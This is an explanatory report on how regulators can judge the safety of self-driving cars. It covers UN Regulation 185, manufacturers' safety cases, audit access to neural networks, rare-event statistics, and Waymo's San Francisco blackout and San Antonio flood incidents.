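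The obvious solution is to simulate drivers who react, but the regulator would then have to validate those drivers too. The problems with the two official driver models suggest this will be difficult. Reactive traffic also makes tests harder to repeat, because a small change in the car's behaviour can change how all the other drivers behave. Shinde and colleagues knew of no public infrastructure for testing driving abilities in reactive traffic at the scale of a real deployment.

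The last problem is that the manufacturer may change the software after the car passes. Regulation 157 links each approval to a software identification, which the manufacturer must change if an update alters a function the regulation covers. An inspector can use the identification to check which version passed. It is less clear how the rule applies to retraining, which need not target any particular function.

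The safest response is to repeat the tests for every release. At ten seconds each, all 328,125 combinations of abilities and conditions would take one computer 38 days to simulate, or 1,000 computers just under an hour. Track tests can't be sped up that way, and running a full set for each release could delay an urgent safety fix by weeks. A regulator could require the full set of simulations and a small random sample of track tests for every release, and save the full track programme for major changes. The random sample should include new cases, because an update can pass every old test and still introduce a fault they don't cover.

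## Judging the manufacturer's safety case

By the time a manufacturer applies for approval, it has driven test miles, run simulations and tested whether its car brakes for dummies on a track. Each result covers only part of what the car will do on the road, so the manufacturer has to explain why the results together show that the car is safe enough. This written explanation is called a safety case. It consists of a claim, the argument for the claim, and the evidence behind the argument.

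Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An inspector who checks each pump and valve against its standard can miss how two of them might start a fire together.

Vehicle regulators have come to the same view because a pass mark covers only the situation it describes, and nobody can list every situation on an open road. New UN rules on automated driving rely more on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting explained this choice to the UN's vehicle forum in March 2026.

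### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings within its ODD, which covers city streets at up to 30 miles an hour, by day and night, in no more than moderate rain. The manufacturer must quantify this claim, so it promises at most ten failures per million encounters. An encounter occurs when the car approaches a crossing while someone is on it or about to step onto it.

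The car can fail in four ways, and the manufacturer divides the ten failures among them.

| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per million | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car knows where the crossing is | 1 | Survey of the map against the streets | The city announces new crossings before they open |
| It detects the person from at least 25 metres | 5 | One miss in a million recorded encounters | The recordings include every kind of pedestrian |
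| It recognises that the person may cross | 3 | Recorded encounters replayed in simulation | People behave as they did in the recordings |
| It stops before the crossing | 1 | Brake tests on wet and dry tracks | Mechanics keep the tyres and brakes in good order |

The 25 metres come from the stopping distance. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), the car covers 6.7 metres in the half second it needs to react, then another 18 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared.

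The manufacturer argues that every failure to yield must involve at least one of these four faults, so the total cannot exceed ten per million. The evidence for detection seems to fall just within its allowance of five per million, since one miss in a million encounters gives a 95% upper limit of 4.7 per million.

A good safety case also states the strongest reason to doubt its claim, which safety engineers call a defeater. Here, the defeater is that a parked van could hide a child from the car's cameras until the child steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car needs 25 metres to stop. The manufacturer answers that the car slows down wherever something blocks its view of the kerb. To stop within 10 metres, it would have to be travelling at about 17 miles an hour or less. An inspector can park a van at the kerb and use a speed gun to check that the car slows to that speed.

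### How an assessor would attack it

The assessor should first check how the million encounters were selected. If the car's own detector decided which recordings contained a pedestrian, the data leave out anyone it never noticed, and those misses go uncounted. The assessor should ask for raw video and have people pick out 10,000 encounters by eye. If the car missed two of those pedestrians, its estimated miss rate would be 200 per million, and the assessor could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 35 per million, seven times the allowance.

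The figure is also an average, so it can hide a higher miss rate in some conditions. If only 20,000 of the encounters took place at night in the rain, and the single miss was one of them, the upper limit for wet nights would be 237 misses per million, about 47 times the allowance. The manufacturer could collect more recordings or take wet nights out of the ODD. It could also have the car slow to 20 miles an hour on wet nights, so that it needs to detect people from only 12.5 metres away, and then show how reliably it detects them at that distance.

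The assessor should also ask which software version each recording comes from. If 600,000 recordings come from earlier versions and the miss comes from the current one, the current version has one miss in 400,000 encounters, and the upper limit on its miss rate is 12 per million.

Adding the four sub-claims together has a subtler weakness. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the assessor needs 98.75% confidence in each part. At that level, one miss in a million gives an upper limit of 6.4 per million, so the detection evidence no longer meets its allowance.

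Finally, the claim may be too narrow. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside marked crossings. Even a flawless safety case about marked crossings would not have covered her situation, so an assessor has to look for missing claims as well as weak ones.

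These attacks require raw recordings, software version numbers and enough statistical skill to notice what the manufacturer's averages hide, but no knowledge of the neural network.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical content, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. It needed two because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards. Both sets of rules use the competent and careful driver as their benchmark.

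UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must validate the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After approval, it must monitor the cars and report how they perform, and each car must store safety-relevant data.

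The January draft gives more detail on several of these. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if the written case does not persuade them. They must be able to retrieve a car's stored data through an electronic interface, in a standard format, with the manufacturer's explanation of what the entries mean. The performance requirements are broad. For instance, the ADS must detect and respond to relevant objects, but the draft does not specify a detection distance or miss rate. Later amendments changed the clauses on fallback and data recording.

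A safety case describes one version of the software, so a car that kept learning from its own trips would soon stop matching the evidence. FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organisations, told a UN discussion that regulators should not allow learning in operation. A year later, the carmakers' international association, OICA, agreed that any new version of AI software that matters for approval must also be approved (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). On that view, a car that changed its own driving software in use would be running an unapproved version. Manufacturers already tend to train, test and freeze a version before they release it, a sequence that a UN telecommunications expert praised in CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023).

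### Where the rules bind

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Members that apply a regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A member can also accept the regulation but choose from the outset not to apply it. The secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that the regulation should take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

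Mutual recognition saves a lot of repeated work, but it makes other countries depend on the first assessor. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A country could therefore admit a car based on a safety case that none of its own officials is able to evaluate.

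Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country decides whether to write into law. China has moved fastest. Its delegate said in January that the national rules would follow the draft regulation and add more detailed provisions. China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

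In Britain, a manufacturer will still need authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements at the approval stage, and Britain to handle licensing and regulate vehicles in use.

The UN rules are also unfinished. A guidance document on how to interpret them could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first applicants under Regulation 185 may have to apply without it. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. A British paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements that no assessment provision covers and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. An authority that followed the text exactly could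 therefore approve a car without checking that it meets every requirement.

### What the United States has done

American delegates supported the rules at the UN and said they were proud of the work. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft for 30 days from 23 January. Under the 1998 agreement, each member is expected to begin its national process and to explain in writing if it cannot adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is hard to turn into a test that two laboratories would score the same way.

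For now, NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance, which a manufacturer could ignore without breaking any law. On 31 July 2026, it opened a consultation on topics that include the safety case and the safety management system, and it is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require safety cases nationally and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. But in June, Covington thought a federal framework was still uncertain.

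California has not waited for Congress and already requires a safety case for a permit under its April 2026 rules. Manufacturers can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case should address, and it calls for independent assessment, but it sets no minimum level of safety for the vehicle. In the crossing example, it would prompt the manufacturer to consider hidden pedestrians and mislabelled recordings, but it has no threshold for judging whether ten failures per million is acceptable.

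| Rule | Who must follow it | Who judges the safety case | Can a weak case keep the car off the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturers that want approval in countries applying it | The approval authority | Yes |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Nobody, until a country adopts it | Whoever that country appoints | Depends on the country |
| California's 2026 rules | Manufacturers that want a permit | The DMV, with outside experts if it wishes | Yes |
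| UL 4600 | Manufacturers that choose to | An independent assessor | Only if a regulator or customer insists on it |
| NHTSA's planned guidance | Nobody | Undecided | No |

### What commenters objected to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, supported ratifying the global regulation but objected that its careful-driver standard has no baseline and no method of proof. The Alliance also called the rule that a car's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, since a sensor can become blocked and other people drive unpredictably. It preferred the test of unreasonable risk.

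Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, shares the carmakers' complaint about the careful driver. It told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical person is insufficient without objective criteria. Since carmakers and a consumer group both say that nobody can tell whether a car meets the standard, they are probably right. The carmakers would fall back on unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure and leaves the first judgement with the company, while Consumer Reports wants criteria that NHTSA can enforce. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars, in which a car would have to detect people and objects as well as a human driver does. This test is much like the detection sub-claim in the crossing example.

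The two groups also disagree about who should evaluate the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that without independent evaluation, the safety case will become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. AAMVA (2026), the association of the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asked for independent review, approval before deployment, public summaries and regular updates. The Alliance opposes requiring approval before deployment. It argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft calls for, and that long reviews would delay cars that could save lives.

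The Alliance has an interest in saying so, but NHTSA's thin staffing suggests that it has a point about the agency's capacity. The Alliance proposes instead that officials audit the documents through existing enforcement, mostly after deployment. That would not solve the problem, because an official who cannot judge the crossing case before the cars are on the road will be no better at it afterwards.

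Another complaint, about lawsuits, deserves more attention than it has had. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and the Alliance worries that lawyers will use a company's own safety analysis as an admission of fault. If an engineer writes "we are unsure about wet nights", a future plaintiff may quote it in court. That gives companies a reason to keep doubts out of writing, where a regulator most needs them. The Alliance asks for legal protection of internal safety analyses. This seems reasonable if the protection is limited to candid discussion of hazards and excludes test results, recordings and any decision to release a car despite a known fault.

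### Auditing how the company works

Because the software keeps changing after approval, regulators also examine the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for handling risk. The draft global regulation requires regular independent audits, both internal and external.

An auditor can check a company's safety procedures by tracing how the company handled a single event. Suppose a test car stopped late for a pedestrian. The auditor would ask when the company noticed, who judged the event's severity, what engineers changed, and whether every later version had to be tested on the same scene in simulation. If the late stop appears in the car's log but not in the company's risk register, the procedure has failed, however good the manual is. The auditor should choose the event from the raw logs, because a company will choose examples it handled well.

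The Alliance objects that the draft does not specify auditors' qualifications, how often they should visit, or whether one country's audit counts in another. The European Commission has since proposed common audit provisions and mutual recognition of the certificates. The Alliance also argues, correctly, that regulating a process does not set a minimum level of safety. The audit makes the safety case more likely to stay true after the next update, but the regulator still needs crash and test data to know how well the car drives.

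The evidence may also be spread across several companies. British officials are considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do for lights and tyres. A software supplier would then not have to repeat the assessment for every model. In their paper, the officials warn that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the crossing example, the 25 metres depend on both the detection records and the brake tests, which different firms might hold.

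### When the document is better than the machine

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. BAE Systems, the contractor, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had signed off the work without reading the reports.

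The same could happen with a car that has driven millions of miles without a serious crash. Its makers will find it hard to write down, with any conviction, why it might be unsafe.

A related danger is selective evidence, which can occur without dishonesty. Suppose the car misses pedestrians at exactly the allowed rate, five per million. The 3/n rule demands 600,000 encounters without a miss, and this car has a 5% chance of achieving that. If the manufacturer has 20 separate sets of recordings, each with 600,000 encounters, there is a 64% chance that at least one set has no misses. An engineer could sincerely believe that this set is the most relevant and submit it. The assessor would then see what looks like strong evidence and have no way of knowing about the other 19 sets.

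The usual response is independent assessment, but its value depends on who does it and what they see. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from inside the company, provided they are separate from the developers. These reviewers would know the system well and could start at once, but they would depend on the company for promotion. An external assessor whom the manufacturer pays has a milder conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce it by appointing the assessor itself and billing the manufacturer. Independence alone would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, since QinetiQ was a separate company.

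A duty to disclose counter-evidence deals more directly with the 20 sets of recordings. The manufacturer would register each test's purpose and pass mark before running it, then report every result, including failures and abandoned runs. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The regulation could also require the manufacturer to list known defeaters and say which remain open. However, developers run simulations constantly, and registering all of them would overwhelm the assessor. The manufacturer need only register the tests it intends to cite and keep records of the rest for inspection.

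Penalties discourage concealment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. American penalties have been light. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, after admitting that it had filed a false report about the pedestrian its car dragged. Penalties work only against people who know the truth, and the Nimrod team mostly failed to look for problems, so a regulator needs the audits as well.

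### Whether assessors need to look inside

None of this involves inspecting the neural network itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which is about AI systems in general, argues that outside testing alone cannot support a serious audit. According to the paper, auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs will miss failures they could find with access to the weights, and will struggle to explain those they do find.

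Part of their argument is about efficiency, and it applies well to cars. Suppose an assessor wants to know which small changes to a million-pixel camera image would make the detector miss a pedestrian. From outside, testing each pixel separately takes a million runs. With access to the weights, a standard calculation called backpropagation gives the sensitivity to every pixel at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. The assessor can then use those sensitivities to search for an image that the detector gets wrong. The assessor doesn't need to understand the weights to do this, which people in the dispute often overlook. Many of the failures found this way will be pixel patterns that no street would produce, so the assessor still has to recreate each one in a realistic scene.

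Casper and colleagues also ask for access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface, so that the developer never has to hand over the weights. That would address much of the worry about trade secrets.

The case for outside testing is practical. FIA told the same UN discussion in 2021 that the black-box approach was critical for safety, alongside road tests, simulation and audits. CLEPA and OICA, which represent suppliers and carmakers, said in 2023 that the existing rules still worked for machine learning. Authorities have approved brakes and licensed human drivers for a century based on how they perform. A regulator can also learn more about the risk on the streets of Phoenix from Waymo's crash record than it could at present from inspecting the system's weights. But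 that record exists only because the cars have already driven there. A company applying to start has nothing comparable, so regulators most need inside access before deployment.

Others want driving systems that explain their decisions. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental transport body, recommends designing AI systems to show how specific inputs lead to specific decisions, which it says would keep known risks from resurfacing. Japan raised a related worry at the UN in October 2026 about end-to-end systems, in which one network handles the whole driving task. After a crash, investigators may be unable to reproduce the decision or find its root cause. For example, they might not know whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and expected her to wait. Without knowing the cause, engineers cannot know what to fix, and the regulator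 cannot tell whether retraining has fixed the fault.

This is the strongest reason to care about interpretability, but an unreliable explanation could be worse than none. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on. With some of the methods, the highlighted image barely changed when they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. An assessor who trusted such an image might see a pedestrian outlined but would learn nothing about how the car's network works. Until methods pass such checks, regulators should treat explanations as leads for further testing and give them little weight as evidence of safety.

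### Records that need no reading of the network

A regulator can ask for a good deal today without settling the argument about weights. For the crossing case, it could demand:

- the identification of the exact software version behind each result;
- raw sensor recordings, from which the assessor picks a sample;
- an inventory of the training data by place, weather, light and type of pedestrian, including wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles;
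- the instructions given to the people who labelled those data, and how often two of them disagreed;
- every registered test result, with the failures;
- the list of objects the car detected before each late stop, and the path it planned;
- how often a separate safety check overruled the planned path;
- the minutes of the decision to release the software, with any dissent.

The training inventory is often the quickest way to find a gap. If only 40 of two million labelled pedestrians use wheelchairs, the assessor knows where to test first. ITF also recommends that authorities or vetted third parties be able to check how companies gather and process this data. It cautions that artificial data can fill gaps for rare cases but may introduce its own biases.

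The list of detected objects is less dependable for an end-to-end system. Its makers can train the network to produce the list as a side task, but the steering may rely on other information inside the network. An assessor can test the link by removing a pedestrian from a recorded scene and running it again. If the pedestrian disappears from the list and the car still brakes, the list did not fully explain the braking.

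## Rare conditions that the rules did not foresee

All the records an assessor can demand describe conditions that someone chose to test or that a car has already encountered. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. On 20 April 2026, a flood swept one of its cars into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. No permit had barred the cars from the affected streets in either city.

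### Four ways a rule can miss a danger

| Failure | Example | Why the rule doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the condition | A street protest | No rule mentions it |
| The car misses a listed condition | Roadworks that the car does not recognise | The rule never takes effect |
| Permitted conditions are dangerous together | A long traffic jam and a low battery | Each condition is allowed by itself |
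| One event hits the whole fleet | A power cut across a district | The rule treats each car separately |

Waymo has encountered all four. It halted service during protests in Los Angeles, according to Government Technology. It recalled cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the cars failed to recognise the zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, San Francisco's traffic jammed for so long that idling Waymos ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

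Listing more conditions, using a better sensor and testing more combinations would each help with one of these failures, but none would help when every robotaxi in a city stops at once.

### Why rarity defeats measurement

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the underlying problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). They argue that it arises both because dangerous events are rare and because driving has so many variables that each event can take an enormous number of forms.

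Suppose a car meets a situation once in a million miles and mishandles it one time in ten, so it fails once in ten million miles. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, the same number as for deaths, and therefore 960 million miles. Waymo's entire record of 271 million miles would contain about 27 failures. The distance required grows as the car improves, so if an update halves the failure rate, estimating the new rate to the same precision takes 1.9 billion miles.

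Rarity also slows learning. If one recorded second in ten million shows a dangerous event, and engineers train a network on random batches of 1,000 seconds, only one batch in 10,000 contains such an event. In later work on simulated traffic, Feng addressed this by discarding the uneventful moments.

Simulation, though, can only estimate the risk from conditions that the simulator includes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines that risk as the probability of a dangerous drive, P₀(f(X) ≤ γ). X is a set of traffic conditions, f(X) measures how safely the drive goes, γ is the danger threshold, and P₀ is the assumed probability of each set of conditions. If a simulator has no setting for failed traffic lights, a blackout has a probability of zero. Importance sampling can make rare events occur more often in the simulation, but it cannot add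 events that the simulator leaves out.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises may have a "heavy tail", meaning that much of the danger may come from a huge number of different events, each extremely rare. If so, companies may never reach acceptable safety by driving, finding faults and fixing them. The table compares two invented worlds. In both, a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once per 100,000 miles.

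| | 10 kinds of surprise | 10,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Surprises in the first 3 million miles | 30 | 30 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| Drop in danger if engineers fix every kind seen | 95% | 0.3% |

In the heavy-tailed scenario, a fleet would have met only 24% of the kinds of conditions after 271 million miles. Nobody knows how closely real roads match this scenario, but a company's own log can offer some evidence.

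### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the number of kinds of condition seen exactly once predicts how often a new kind will turn up.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and logs every unusual condition by kind, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the fleet will encounter kinds missing from that log about 40 times in the next million miles.

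If a kind of condition occurs λ times per million miles on average, the chance that it appears exactly once in the first million miles is λe^(−λ). The chance that it doesn't appear at all in those miles is e^(−λ). Multiplying that chance by the λ occurrences expected in the next million miles also gives λe^(−λ). The two results are equal for every kind of condition, so their totals across all kinds are equal too, whatever the individual rates are.

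A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should therefore have about 160 encounters in the first week with kinds of conditions that are not in the log. The number of new kinds will be somewhat lower, because some will occur more than once. If the cars handle 99% of these encounters well, they will still mishandle one or two a week.

The estimate assumes that conditions occur independently and at steady rates. It also assumes that the company sorts them consistently. An engineer who splits "flood" into "flood by day" and "flood by night" can raise the number of kinds of condition seen only once, even if nothing changes on the road. The log omits conditions that the car fails to notice, so the estimate may be too low.

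A blackout can disable many traffic signals at once, so encounters with dark signals can't be assumed to be independent events. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. A log that counted each junction separately would make dark signals look common, even though a single fire caused nearly all of these.

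The assumption of steady rates does not hold when a company enters a new city. Conditions that never occurred in Phoenix may occur every spring in Texas, and nobody can predict them from the Phoenix log. Waymo opened in San Antonio in late February 2026, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), and lost a car to a flood within two months. A regulator could ask for a separate log for each city and track how quickly the number of new kinds of conditions falls. The regulator would not need access to the neural network, but would have to check how the company defines a kind.

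### The San Francisco power outage

Waymo's permit allowed its cars to drive in San Francisco at all hours, and its published limits did not require them to leave when traffic lights lost power.

Waymo had prepared its cars for traffic lights that go dark. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member elsewhere, to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how this process went wrong.

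| Time on 20 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the normal number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them back |

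Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars.

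Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals, since traffic jams and erratic drivers caused some of them. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced others to swerve around them. According to SFCTA, Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

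The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that emergency staff had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

The timing suggests that nightfall may have combined with the dead traffic lights to cause the surge in requests. In late December, the sun sets in San Francisco just before five, almost exactly when the requests surged. Waymo doesn't mention the sunset, and the growing number of blocked streets could explain the surge equally well. But a dead traffic light is harder to recognise at night, and daytime tests with dead signals would not have shown that.

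The fallback didn't help because each car's software had detected no failure. The car was inside its ODD, its sensors worked, and it had sent a query and was waiting for the reply. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, considers this a flaw in how the industry defines a safe fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, because it relies on a person to resolve the problem. He wants the SAE definitions to set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop.

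Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It also told the city it was training its hotline staff and sorting problems by urgency. The most useful change is that Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often, but this also means staff check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo says its cars handled dark signals in the "vast majority" of situations but gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much those checks improved safety.

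### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and says they worked in smaller outages. One car waiting at one junction causes little disruption.

Suppose a car that never requests help makes a dangerous mistake at one dark signal in 100,000. Over 7,000 crossings, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 7%. That risk has to be weighed against up to 1,593 stops, which total at least 53 hours, and an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. At that error rate, the cars should have kept going. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the fleet would make about seven dangerous mistakes, and requesting help could well be worth the delay. A regulator who knows only that the car "stops when unsure" cannot tell which case applies.

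A driver who comes up behind a stationary car at 40 miles an hour needs about 59 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared. At night in heavy rain, the driver may not see the car in time. A rule that requires a car to stop should therefore also specify where, for how long, and who must come if it cannot move again.

Waymo's safety statistics count harm only when there is a crash, so a fleet could delay dozens of ambulances and still report a 95% reduction in serious injuries.

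### Why the cars do not fail independently

All of Waymo's cars run closely related versions of one program, depend on one group of remote staff and charge at a few depots, so a condition that makes one car fail can make hundreds fail within an hour.

Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they fail independently, about eight get stuck each day, and the number rarely reaches 20. If the failures share a cause, there may be 99 days when no car gets stuck, followed by one when all 829 do. Both cases average about eight a day, but a city that can tow eight cars a day without much trouble cannot tow 829 in one evening. A safety report that gave only the average would not show which case applied.

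The 3/n rule also assumes that events are independent. Evidence about how a fleet handles blackouts comes from the number of blackouts it has been through, not the millions of miles it has driven between them. Success in small outages is also weak evidence about large ones, because a small outage never fills the queue for remote help.

Smith points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Coordinating this is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately.

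### The flooded road in San Antonio

Texas had even less control over Waymo's cars than California did. The state's law on automated vehicles took effect in September 2025, but companies did not need authorisation until 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. On 20 April, therefore, only Waymo itself limited the weather in which its cars drove.

Heavy rain fell on San Antonio that day. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in force, both marked "considerable", and that rescuers carried out at least one swift-water rescue. An empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) adds that floodwater had stranded another Waymo in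 the city earlier that month.

The danger came from the combination of deep water and a fast road. Floodwater itself was a known condition, since Khastgir's standard includes it and Waymo had previously paused its service for floods in Phoenix. The car also detected the water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

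The report's space for the cause is blank. Waymo may have programmed its cars to avoid stopping on fast roads, where another vehicle might hit them from behind. Driving on would be sensible for a puddle, and a car cannot easily judge the depth of muddy water from its surface. Whatever the reason, the software continued driving, so the fallback never began.

Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

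The temporary remedy failed within weeks. On 20 May, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reports that it reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo used such alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for bad weather (Quartz, 2026). They would have been enough in San Antonio, where two warnings were in force.

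Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Passenger service resumed in San Antonio in September. By then, CultureMap San Antonio reported, Waymo had changed its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route.

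Texas now requires a company to show that its cars can reach a "minimal risk condition" if the system fails, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). This requirement probably would not have saved the car in San Antonio, because its system was working as Waymo had built it. TxDMV also tells police that it may act against a company only if a vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury. Driving into a flood probably qualifies, but a few hundred cars that only block the streets might not.

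### Wider margins and detectors for the unfamiliar

The simplest remedy is to stop driving before conditions reach the limit. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused before the next storm arrived, with heavy rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year, in the forecast (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The mayor announced the second pause, although the city has no power to order one.

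Pausing also carries a risk, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Suppose a pause removes 100,000 Waymo miles, and people drive half of them. At the average injury-crash rates given earlier, the Waymo miles would lead to 0.07 crashes and the human-driven miles to 0.19. Storms will change both figures, but the added risk from a one-day pause looks small compared with the risk of a car ending up in a creek with passengers inside. However, a wider margin only works for dangers that someone can forecast, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

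Detectors for unfamiliar input are meant to catch conditions that the rules did not foresee. They compare sensor data with the car's training data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* compares detecting rare events to diagnosing a rare disease, where most positive results are false even when the test is good.

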